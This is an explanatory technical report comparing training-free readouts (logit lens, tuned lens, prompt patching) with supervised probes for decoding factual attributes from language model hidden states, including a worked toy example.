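# Reading factual attributes from language model hidden states: training-free readouts compared with supervised probes

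## What does it mean to read a fact from a model's hidden state?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model puts most of its probability on "trumpet". It learned this fact during training, which set its parameters using large amounts of text. Interpretability researchers study the computation between a network's input and its output. They want to know where in that computation the fact first appears, and whether they can find it there without letting the model finish the sentence.

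When a language model processes the words "Miles Davis", it builds a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can often recover facts about a person from such vectors, including occupation, instrument and native language. Some train a small classifier, called a supervised probe, on labelled vectors. Others train nothing and use the model's own parts to turn the vector into words. The two approaches sometimes give different answers, and it is not always obvious which to believe, partly because "the fact is in the vector" can mean several things.

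### Tokens, layers and the output matrix

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), for example, the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Much of the work on reading facts began with these two models, which are old and small by current standards.

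Every layer adds two things to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token's vector at a time. In symbols, for token $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a$ is the attention contribution, $m$ is the MLP contribution, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. For a six-token prompt, GPT-J computes 168 hidden states, and a researcher can copy or overwrite any of them.

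To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state after the final layer by the output matrix, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. No other hidden state is multiplied by the output matrix at this step, so whatever the model has computed at the word "Davis" can affect the next token only if attention carries it forward to the end of the prompt.

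### Facts as subject, relation and object

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, country of, United States). The object is also called the attribute value. For the same subject and the relation "occupation of", the object is "musician". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) also uses Miles Davis as an example, with the relation "plays the instrument".

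A fact can be split into a subject, a relation, and an object. The hidden state supplies the subject, and the researcher supplies the relation by choosing which classifier to train or which question to ask. The readout should then return the object, and a different object when the relation changes.

### Why experiments read the last token of the name

In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At "Miles", the network cannot yet distinguish Miles Davis from any other Miles, and "Davis" is the first position where the whole name is available. In this report, the entity state is the hidden state at the last token of an entity's name (many papers use the term "subject representation"). Nearly every experiment on reading facts starts from it.

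Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence that the hidden state at the subject's last token is important. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every hidden state. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single saved hidden state, and measured how much of the probability of the right answer ("Seattle") returned. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, and most of that effect came through the MLPs.

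Geva and colleagues then looked at what builds up in the entity state. They multiplied the state at each layer by the output matrix, as though it were a final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They also collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared among them. The share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the averaged embeddings of the name, and rose to nearly 50% by the upper layers. Switching off the early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The literature calls this build-up enrichment.

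I would not read "close to 50%" as "half of these tokens are facts".

A word from a Wikipedia paragraph about Iron Man is related to him but is not by itself a fact about him, and the top tokens for Iron Man in GPT-2 include "3" and "2". Projection into the vocabulary also works worse in early layers, so part of the rise across layers may come from the projection improving with depth. Geva and colleagues raise this second problem but think it is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

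*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts hidden states into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe them. In one example, the states came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The states from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 the description was of a royal title, and at layer 6 it was of Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage. Over these layers, the last token's hidden state had gradually taken in information from the words before it.

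Enrichment explains why the entity state holds many facts, but answering a prompt requires only one. Geva and colleagues studied how the model selects that fact by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to certain earlier words. Blocking the relation's words cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's words cut it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers. So the end of the prompt takes in the relation first and then information from the entity state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the output of attention at some layer already had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In the entity state, that token ranked about 1,000th on average at the point of extraction.

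How easily a fact can be read from an entity's hidden state depends on the layer. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues could read an athlete's sport with a linear map at layers 7 to 17, but their success rate fell sharply after that. They suspect that late layers discard facts about the entity to make room for predicting the next word. The drop disappeared when they rewrote the prompts so that the sport came right after the name, which supports this explanation. Reading facts therefore requires choosing a layer, and a bad choice can make a fact seem to be missing.

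Later work also points to the last subject token, but the component most involved in recall varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds recall concentrated more in attention in models built on the Qwen architecture. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the noise-and-restore experiment on four models that generate text by filling in masked positions, and again finds an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by the MLPs. This is a little surprising because such models need not work from left to right, so the argument from one-way attention does not obviously apply to them.

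### Decodable, used, or what the model would say

Suppose a procedure takes the entity state for Miles Davis and returns "United States". The weakest conclusion is that the attribute can be decoded, meaning that some function maps the state to the right country and does so for people it has not seen before. Even this conclusion needs checking, because a probe can memorise patterns in its training labels. Researchers therefore measure a probe's selectivity, which is how far its success depends on information in the state. In prompt patching, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the model goes on computing after the insertion and can add information that was not in the state. A state that carried only "American-sounding jazz trumpeter" might still produce "United States".

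A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be the wrong kind of function or be applied to the wrong layer.

Decoding an attribute from a hidden state cannot establish the stronger conclusion that the model uses the attribute when it produces its output. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model learn separately, and that the probe's accuracy does not show which parts of the state the later layers act on. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

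To show that a model uses a fact in its hidden state, a researcher has to change the state and watch the output. Hernandez and colleagues did this by inverting the linear map they had computed for "plays the instrument". This gave them the change to add to the entity state of Miles Davis to turn him from a trumpeter into a guitarist, with the target taken from Cat Stevens. GPT-J then continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Another test, amnesic probing, removes from the state the direction a probe relies on and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage something else. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

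The third conclusion is about behaviour, that the model would say "United States" if asked for Miles Davis's country. This can be false even when the other two conclusions are true. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the statement a third time. The model ranked the true answer first in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Their linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%, so the true answer was often decodable when the model did not give it.

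The gap also appears when the prompt isn't designed to elicit a wrong answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares scores computed inside a model with scores based on its outputs, measuring how well each ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Across three models, the internal scores did better by an average relative margin of 40%. This is useful for finding facts a model suppresses or doesn't express, but it is a problem for using a readout to predict what the model will answer. If a model wrongly places a minor trombonist in Canada, a probe trained on true labels may well return "United States", which is the correct country but not the model's answer.

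Barez and colleagues conclude that vocabulary projection, prompt patching and probes mainly reveal what can be decoded from a hidden state, and leave open whether the model uses it. A probe trained on facts from a database learns to predict what is true in the world. Projection and patching pass the state through the model's own weights, so there is some reason to expect their answers to resemble the model's. The linear relational embedding of Hernandez and colleagues is a linear map computed from the derivatives of the model's own computation, and it can be run in reverse to test whether the model uses the information.

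### The relations dataset

Most comparisons between these methods use a dataset from Hernandez and colleagues that covers 47 relations and a little over 11,000 subject–object pairs. Twenty-six of the relations are factual. The rest cover common sense (the colour of a banana), language (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). Each relation comes with a template, such as "[subject] plays the", that prompts a model to produce the object.

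The relations differ in size and difficulty. "Person occupation" has 821 pairs and "person plays instrument" has 513, while "country currency" has 30. With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J correctly completes about 132 of the 821 occupation pairs, but about 798 of the 947 pairs that match a landmark to its continent. No relation links a person to their country. The closest are native language for people and "landmark in country" for places.

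Two evaluation choices affect every result built on this data. The first is that an answer counts as correct if its first token matches, so a readout that produces "United" for a landmark in London gets full credit, and would also get it for a landmark in New York. The second is that the evaluation keeps only the facts that the model under test already completes correctly, which for GPT-J leaves about half of the pairs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues filter in a similar way, accepting a fact if the object appears within the model's next 20 tokens. They then drop relations with fewer than 15 examples, leaving 12 relations and 1,453 datapoints.

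The filter makes sense because there is little point in searching a hidden state for a fact the model may never have learned. But it also makes the true answer and the model's own answer nearly always the same on this data, so we can't tell from a high score which of the two a method is reading.

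## How does each method turn a hidden state into an answer?

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 XL on a sentence that mentions Miles Davis and saves the hidden state at "Davis" after layer 24. The researcher wants to get the word "musician" from this state, which is a list of 1,600 numbers. Vocabulary projection, prompt patching and a supervised probe can all start from the same list. They differ mainly in whether and how the researcher can specify that the question is about his occupation. In prompt patching, the researcher writes the question in words. With a probe, the researcher specifies it through the labels on the training examples, while vocabulary projection has no way to specify it.

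### Vocabulary projection

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced vocabulary projection in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. It is the readout that Geva and colleagues used to find "quarterback" in the state for Joe Montana. The post calls it the "logit lens", because the scores that go into softmax are known as logits. For a hidden state $h$ and output matrix $W_U$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

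Norm, the network's final normalisation, subtracts the mean of the state's 1,600 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each one by learned constants. A token's score is the dot product of its row in $W_U$ with the normalised state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues omit Norm from their written formula, but omitting it from the code can change the top token, because subtracting the mean and applying the learned constants can change the ranking.

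The projection skips every layer above the one it reads. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this leaves behind. Since each layer adds its output to the state, the model's real scores are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

where $a$ and $m$ are again the attention and MLP contributions, here from the layers still to come. Vocabulary projection sets the whole sum to zero. From layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, that discards the work of 24 layers.

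*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons to expect readable output anyway. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so it can easily leave the vector mostly unchanged, which tends to keep all layers in the same coordinate system. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which encourages the model to spread a computation over many small changes. Neither reason guarantees readable output, because a network that rotated all its vectors at every layer could compute the same function as GPT-2 without losing information, and projection would still return nonsense.

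For Miles Davis, the projection gives each of 50,257 tokens a probability of coming after "Davis". The most likely token is probably something like "and" or "was", since few sentences put "musician" straight after the name. To get an occupation, the researcher can look for one among the top tokens, as Geva and colleagues did with their lists of 50, or compare only the scores of a few candidate words, such as "musician", "actor" and "politician". Comparing candidates turns the projection into a classifier that needs a list of possible answers but no labelled people. Both approaches must handle other correct answers, such as "trumpeter" and "composer", and occupations that split into several tokens, because the projection scores only one token at a time.

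### The tuned lens: projection with a fitted map

Hidden states in the middle layers don't always share the coordinate system of the final layer, which the output matrix is trained to decode. Belrose and colleagues found that a few dimensions have very large variance in some layers but not in others, and that the correlations between dimensions drift with depth. They also found that projection favours certain tokens when averaged over a lot of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

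Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $b_\ell$, and applies it before projecting:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that $p$ comes as close as possible, as measured by KL divergence, to the model's own final prediction. Every map starts as the identity and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 XL, each layer's map has roughly 2.6 million parameters. The training text needs no labels because the target is the model's own output. However, the tuned lens does not count as a training-free readout, because its parameters are fitted.

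Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the name "tuned lens" for a slightly different method. They fit the map by least squares on 10,000 text samples, so that the mapped state is close to the final-layer state. When they report outperforming the tuned lens, they mean this version.

The main problem with using the tuned lens to read facts is that Belrose and colleagues train it to match the model's final next-token prediction. If the model would continue "Miles Davis" with "was", a perfect tuned lens also returns "was". Matching the final output more closely could even lower the rank of "musician".

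### Prompt patching

Prompt patching keeps the later layers and gives them a question to work on. In the notation of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a source prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$ pick out the hidden state. Five more choices determine how to read it: a target prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in that prompt, a mapping $f$, a target model $M^*$ and a target layer $\ell^*$. For Miles Davis, the procedure could go like this:

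1. Run $M$ on the source prompt "a record by Miles Davis" and save the state at "Davis" after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply $f$ to it. In the basic version, $f$ is the identity and leaves the state as it is.
3. Run $M^*$, usually the same model, on the target prompt "The occupation of x" up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the state at the placeholder "x" with the saved one, run the remaining layers, and let the model continue the text.

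In symbols, the overwriting step is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The researcher then checks whether the generated text contains "musician". In a real example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' slides, the source text includes the words "returning Thurman Munson to the team's", referring to the baseball player, and the target prompt is "In their sport, the position played by x". The model's continuation calls him the Yankees' catcher and then discusses the position's importance. The answer counts as correct because the continuation contains "catcher".

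Changing the target prompt changes the question but not the state. The slides also show a state for Cape Town, taken from layer 3 of Vicuna 13B and inserted into three prompts. "Tell me a story about X" gives a story about a girl in Cape Town, and "Generally, the weather in X" gives mild winters and warm summers. "The latitude and longitude of X" gives about 28.6 degrees south and 19.2 degrees east, which is roughly 600 kilometres from the real Cape Town, at about 33.9 degrees south. A patched prompt nearly always yields fluent text, so fluency is not evidence that the state held the answer.

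#### What carries over from the source sentence

Patching takes the state out of its original sentence, so the target model cannot attend to the other source words, but the state may already contain information from them. In "the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis", attention can move information from "trumpeter" into the state at "Davis" before the state is saved. For each subject, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take five Wikipedia passages that mention it and cut each to a window of at most 20 tokens. Some of these windows could easily mention the attribute. A readout that succeeds on such a state may have recovered information from the passage rather than something the model learned in training. The same risk applies to probes that read states taken from running text.

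#### The placeholder stays in the lower layers

Overwriting the placeholder "x" at layer 10 doesn't change what the model computed for it at layers 1 to 9. This doesn't affect the first generated token, which the model computes from the patched state and the other words of the prompt. But every later token also attends to the placeholder at the lower layers, where it is still the letter x. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. In one example, they patch the states for "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B, always using the same source and target layer. Over the first six layers, the descriptions move from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to the socialite. From layer 7 onward, the model describes a placeholder that can stand for any number of things. This is surely because the later patches leave the x in place at more of the lower layers, not because the information about Paris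 Hilton vanished at layer 7.

#### Layers, wording and the number of attempts

GPT-J has 28 layers, so patching the state from each source layer into each target layer gives 784 combinations for each mention of a subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues try all of them and generate up to 20 tokens each time. They count the answer for a source layer as correct if it appears for at least one target layer, so patching gets 28 attempts per state, while a probe gets one.

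The target prompt can be worded as a question ("What is the name of the city?") or an unfinished sentence ("The name of the city is"). Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this choice can strongly influence the output. As rules of thumb, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, suggest starting with the same layer for source and target, choosing an earlier target layer for longer descriptions, and putting the placeholder late in the prompt to limit contamination. They had no general method for choosing a configuration at the time, and complicated prompts might require testing many options.

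#### Knowledge from the decoding model

The layers after the insertion point can add facts that the saved state lacked, and an earlier insertion leaves more layers that can do this. If the researcher saves the state for Miles Davis after layer 3 and inserts it at layer 3 of the target prompt, the MLPs in later layers can still add "musician". Li and colleagues raise this concern for cases where a different model decodes the state, since the answer may then reflect what the decoding model knows about the person rather than what the inspected model knows.

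When $M$ and $M^*$ are different models, their hidden states usually don't share a coordinate system, so $f$ has to translate between them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues learn an affine map for this when they use Vicuna 13B to read Vicuna 7B's hidden states, so the method is no longer training-free. Trained verbalizers fine-tune the decoding model itself to answer questions about hidden states.

### Projection is patching into the last layer

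Vocabulary projection is a special case of prompt patching, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues show. Let both models be the same, let $f$ be the identity, and set $\ell^*$ to the last layer $L$. Once the saved state has replaced the output of the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Both work on one position at a time. The words "The occupation of" have no way to reach the patched state, so the target prompt has no effect and the probabilities for the next token are

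$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

This is exactly the formula for vocabulary projection. If $f$ is a fitted affine map, the same patch gives the tuned lens.

Moving $\ell^*$ down from the last layer lets the prompt take effect. With one layer left, attention can bring in the relation once, while with 20 layers left the model can also enrich the entity state and then extract the object roughly as it usually does. Each extra layer makes the answer easier to extract but makes it harder to conclude that the answer was already in the state.

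A state patched into the last layer determines the first generated token but has no direct effect on later ones, because no attention head reads that layer's output. Under a 20-token criterion, the other 19 tokens are the model's continuation of "The occupation of x" plus that first token. If "musician" appears among those 19, the patched state may have had little to do with it.

### The supervised probe

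Alain and Bengio proposed linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the layers of image classifiers. They found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with each layer towards the output, which makes sense because training forces the classes apart at the last layer. Entity states are not trained this way, and the drop in late layers that Hernandez and colleagues saw in GPT-J is one reason to expect the best layer for a probe to be somewhere in the middle.

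In general, as Belinkov defines it, a probing experiment has a frozen model, a layer to read, a labelled dataset and a classifier that maps the layer's states to the labels. For occupations, the usual classifier is multiclass logistic regression. Each occupation $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and the probability it assigns to occupation $k$ for state $h$ is

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

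This has the same form as vocabulary projection, with $w_k$ where the output matrix has the row for a token. The difference is where the weights come from. Training chooses them to minimise a loss over $N$ labelled people with states $h_n$ and occupations $y_n$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid h_n) + \lambda \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The first part is large when the probe gives the correct occupation a low probability. The second part, the regularisation term, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

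#### Regularisation

Regularisation matters because hidden states have many dimensions. A probe with three occupations on GPT-2 XL has 4,803 parameters, and the researcher may have only 100 labelled people. With fewer people than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode occupation. Control tasks, which Belinkov describes in his review, use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the probe towards simpler solutions that rely on directions many people share. Researchers who don't choose a value still get regularisation if they use logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn, which applies it by default (scikit-learn documentation, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*).

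#### Held-out entities

The test has to use people who do not appear in the training set. If the data is split only by sentence, three of five passages that mention Miles Davis might go into training. The probe can then learn to associate his name with "musician" and get the other two passages right without learning anything about how states represent occupations.

This requirement makes probes unsuitable for some relations. The probe of Ghandeharioun and colleagues takes its classes from the objects in its training data and uses three-fold cross-validation, so each third of the data serves once as the test set. This works well for occupations, because many people share one, but it cannot work for capital cities. If France is in the test set, "Paris" isn't among the training labels, so the probe cannot return it, whatever the state for France contains. A low score on capital cities therefore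 results from the probe's design and isn't evidence about the state.

#### Which layer to probe

Researchers usually train one probe per layer. They can report the average score over layers, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues do, or the score of the best layer. The best layer's score is a fair estimate only if they choose that layer using different people from those they score it on. Otherwise, the score partly reflects luck in choosing among 28 layers.

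*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) probes every layer of several pretrained models and finds that the results vary by entity type. It measures mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average score across models at the best layer was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The input embeddings carried some signal, but considerably less than the middle and late layers.

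A supervised method can rank the right answer against the whole vocabulary instead of a short, fixed list. These probes do this by using labelled examples to learn a linear map from the entity state towards the answer's row in the output matrix. The linear relational embedding of Hernandez and colleagues is a similar map, $W_r s + b_r$.

#### Probes without labels

It is also possible to build something like a probe with no labelled people. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, take the directions for the classes from the class names themselves. For occupations, the recipe would be to run the words "musician", "actor" and "politician" through the model and collect a vector $h_k$ for each. Subtracting their average $\bar{h}$ removes whatever the three have in common, such as being occupations, and leaves a direction for each one:

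$$\hat{d}_k = \frac{h_k - \bar{h}}{\lVert h_k - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

The answer is the class whose direction best matches the hidden state for Miles Davis. Saurez and colleagues argue that this should work because the output matrix and parts of attention read hidden states linearly, so a feature they use must point in a consistent direction across contexts. In LLaMA3-8B, the class word's vector was closer to examples of its own class than to examples of other classes in 86.0% of attention heads for cartoon characters and 97.6% for animals.

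Their evidence does not transfer directly to entity states. They read the outputs of individual attention heads rather than the full hidden state, and their examples include descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Picking the most accurate head also requires labels.

### A worked example in three dimensions

To see why projection and a probe can disagree on the same state, suppose a model's hidden states have only three numbers. In one middle layer, the first number is high for people in show business, the second for people in politics, and the third for people whose names appear in writing about music. The state for Miles Davis is $h = (3, 0, 3)$.

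For the projection, the state first goes through the normalisation. The average of the three numbers is 2 and their standard deviation is about 1.41, so the normalised state is $(0.71, -1.41, 0.71)$. (The learned constants would only complicate the arithmetic, so this toy model has none.) The score for "musician", whose row in the output matrix is $(1, -1, 1)$, is then

$$1 \times 0.71 + (-1) \times (-1.41) + 1 \times 0.71 = 2.83$$

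The probe uses the original state and its own weights, with $b_k = 0$. Its weights for "musician" are $(0, -0.5, 1)$, so the score for "musician" is $0 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 0 + 1 \times 3 = 3$. The table shows the full results, with softmax probabilities over the three occupations.

| Occupation | Row of output matrix | Projection score | Probe weights | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| musician | (1, −1, 1) | 2.83 (33%) | (0, −0.5, 1) | 3.0 (98%) |
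| actor | (3, −1, 0) | 3.54 (67%) | (0.5, −0.5, −1) | −1.5 (1%) |
| politician | (0, 1, 0) | −1.41 (under 1%) | (−0.5, 1, 0) | −1.5 (1%) |

The projection returns "actor" and the probe returns "musician". Both read the same three numbers, and the third contains the information about music. The probe's training data included actors with a high first number and a low third one, so it learned to count the third number against "actor". The rows of the output matrix were trained to work on states from the last layer, and nothing in that training would have taught them to do the same.

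Suppose the toy model has one more layer above this one. The new layer subtracts two thirds of the third number from the first and adds the same amount to the third. The state for Miles Davis becomes $(1, 0, 5)$, or $(-0.46, -0.93, 1.39)$ after normalisation. The scores are now 1.85 for "musician", −0.46 for "actor" and −0.93 for "politician", so "musician" has a probability of 86%. Patching the state in below the new layer would give this result, because the layer still runs. A tuned lens could also give it, because this layer is linear and an affine map can copy it exactly. Real layers are not linear, so a tuned lens can only approximate them.

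The projection can also give the highest probability to a sensible next word that isn't an occupation, which the three-word comparison doesn't show. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "and", with the row $(2, -2, 1)$. Its score for the original state is 4.95, which gives it a probability of 73% and leaves "musician" with 9%.

The probe does better in this example, but it can fail in others. The third number reflects whether a name appears in writing about music, so a record producer could also have the state $(3, 0, 3)$, and the probe would classify him as a musician with 98% confidence. It would classify a painter as a musician, an actor or a politician, because those are its only possible outputs.

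### What each method needs and returns

| | Vocabulary projection | Tuned lens | Prompt patching | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled examples** | None | None, but needs plain text to fit the maps | None | Needed for every attribute |
| **Possible answers** | Any single token | Any single token | Any text | Only the classes in the training data |
| **Forward passes** | One per mention, which covers all layers | One per mention, plus the passes for fitting | One per mention, plus a generation for every pair of layers (784 in GPT-J) and every prompt | One per mention, for training and test examples |
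| **Choices left to the user** | Layer, how to read an attribute off the token list | Layer, fitting text, loss | Source and target layers, prompt wording, placeholder, length of output | Layer, regularisation, list of classes |
| **Where outside knowledge can enter** | Output matrix | Output matrix and fitted maps | Target prompt and all layers after the insertion | Training labels |

The "none" in the first row needs a qualification, because a method that trains no parameters can still depend on labels. If a researcher tries 784 pairs of layers and five prompts on 50 labelled people and keeps the best combination, the result depends on those 50 labels, and a fair test again requires people who weren't used to make the choice. The same applies to picking the best layer for vocabulary projection. A patching result tuned this way can reasonably be compared with a probe trained on the same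 50 people, as long as both are described as using labels.

The last row matters most for interpreting a correct answer. In the toy example, the state did not contain the step from "appears in writing about music" to "musician". The probe learned that step from its labels, and the extra layer had it in its weights. Vocabulary projection adds the least information, but it still adds some. As Saurez and colleagues point out, a model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the rows of the output matrix have to share directions. The rows for related words such as "jazz" and "trumpet" are likely to be similar, so a state that carries only "jazz" will probably also raise the score of "trumpet".

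## How much does projecting into the vocabulary recover?

For Joe Montana, vocabulary projection returned "quarterback", apparently reading a fact directly from the hidden state. Few experiments directly measure how often it returns the specific attribute a researcher wants. Most count loosely related words or test how well the projection predicts the model's next token.

### Why the attribute may be missing

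The model predicts the word after "Davis" by multiplying the final state there by the output matrix. It produces "trumpet" several words later by a different route. An attention head at the later position multiplies the entity state by a matrix of its own, $W_{\text{head}}$, and adds the result to the state there. Leaving out normalisation and the layers in between, the head changes the vocabulary scores at that position by

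$$\alpha\, W_U W_{\text{head}}\, h$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight the head gives to the name. The projection computes $W_U h$ instead. "Trumpet" can score highest in the first expression and low in the second, and training has no reason to correct this, because the model doesn't need to say "trumpet" directly after "Davis".

Sometimes the attention head itself seems to supply the attribute. Geva and colleagues multiplied out the heads' matrices to see which output tokens each head links to each input token. In the cases where attention had extracted the answer, the answer was among some head's ten strongest links for a token of the subject's name 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. One head in GPT-2 links "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam", which gives the right city for the theologian Philippus van Limborch. If that head produces the answer, the entity state only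 has to carry "van". The analysis is approximate because it uses the embeddings of the name's tokens, not the entity state that the head receives.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example of the next word hiding the other information in a state. In the later layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the state at "Japan" projects to "is" in both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". The two states hold different information, as a method described below shows, but these tokens don't reveal the difference.

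Choosing a different layer helps only to a limited extent. Projections from early layers are often unreadable, and Ghandeharioun et al. and Hernandez et al. agree that late states shift towards the next-token prediction. The projection is therefore most reliable in the layers where the state mostly encodes that prediction.

The attribute doesn't always disappear, though. Geva and colleagues list GPT-J's top tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier at several layers. The list begins with "Jr", "Archives" and "ice" at layer 13 and with "hockey" at layer 17. At layer 22 of 28, "NHL" comes first and "hockey" is still near the top.

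The other practical limit is the length of the answer, because the projection scores one token at a time. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, counted the tokens in names from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of sentences with labelled names. With the Pythia tokenizer, 87% of the names in the test set took two or more tokens, and the median was three. One token is usually enough to identify an attribute such as native language, but the first token of a chief executive's name may be a common first name or a fragment of one, which doesn't identify the person.

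### Counting related words

Geva and colleagues found that nearly 50% of the top tokens for an entity state are related to the entity, but what this means depends on how they defined "related". They used 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or a title, which left an average of 58.1 paragraphs per subject for GPT-2 and 54.3 for GPT-J. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, very common words and tokens shorter than three characters. They counted every remaining token as an attribute of the subject, which gave about 1,150 attributes per subject for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J.

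A random draw from the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would land in such a set about 2% of the time, so a rate near 50% is far above chance. The rate was also much higher than at the first token of the name, the token after the name, or the end of the prompt, at least in the middle and upper layers. It was still rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate, and Geva and colleagues give this as one reason for not attributing the trend to the projection.

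The starting rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 was for the averaged embedding of a name. Before any layer had run, the best single token in the name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Names often contain informative words, as "iPod Classic" does, so some of what the projection recovers probably comes from the name itself.

A set of 1,100 words is also a very lenient standard. The list for Joe Montana includes "career", "National" and "Award", which would fit thousands of athletes. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". Any of these would count as an attribute if it appeared in one of the paragraphs about him. For Messier, GPT-2's list at layer 40 contains the Canucks and the Oilers, his former teams, along with the Islanders and the Leafs, for whom he never played. Someone who already knows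 his career can pick out the right teams, but the projection doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

For a single attribute, the average rank of the model's own answer, about 1,000, is more informative. A researcher who reads the top 50 tokens would therefore often miss a fact that the model goes on to state correctly. However, a few answers ranked near the bottom would raise the average a lot, and many others could still be well inside the top 50.

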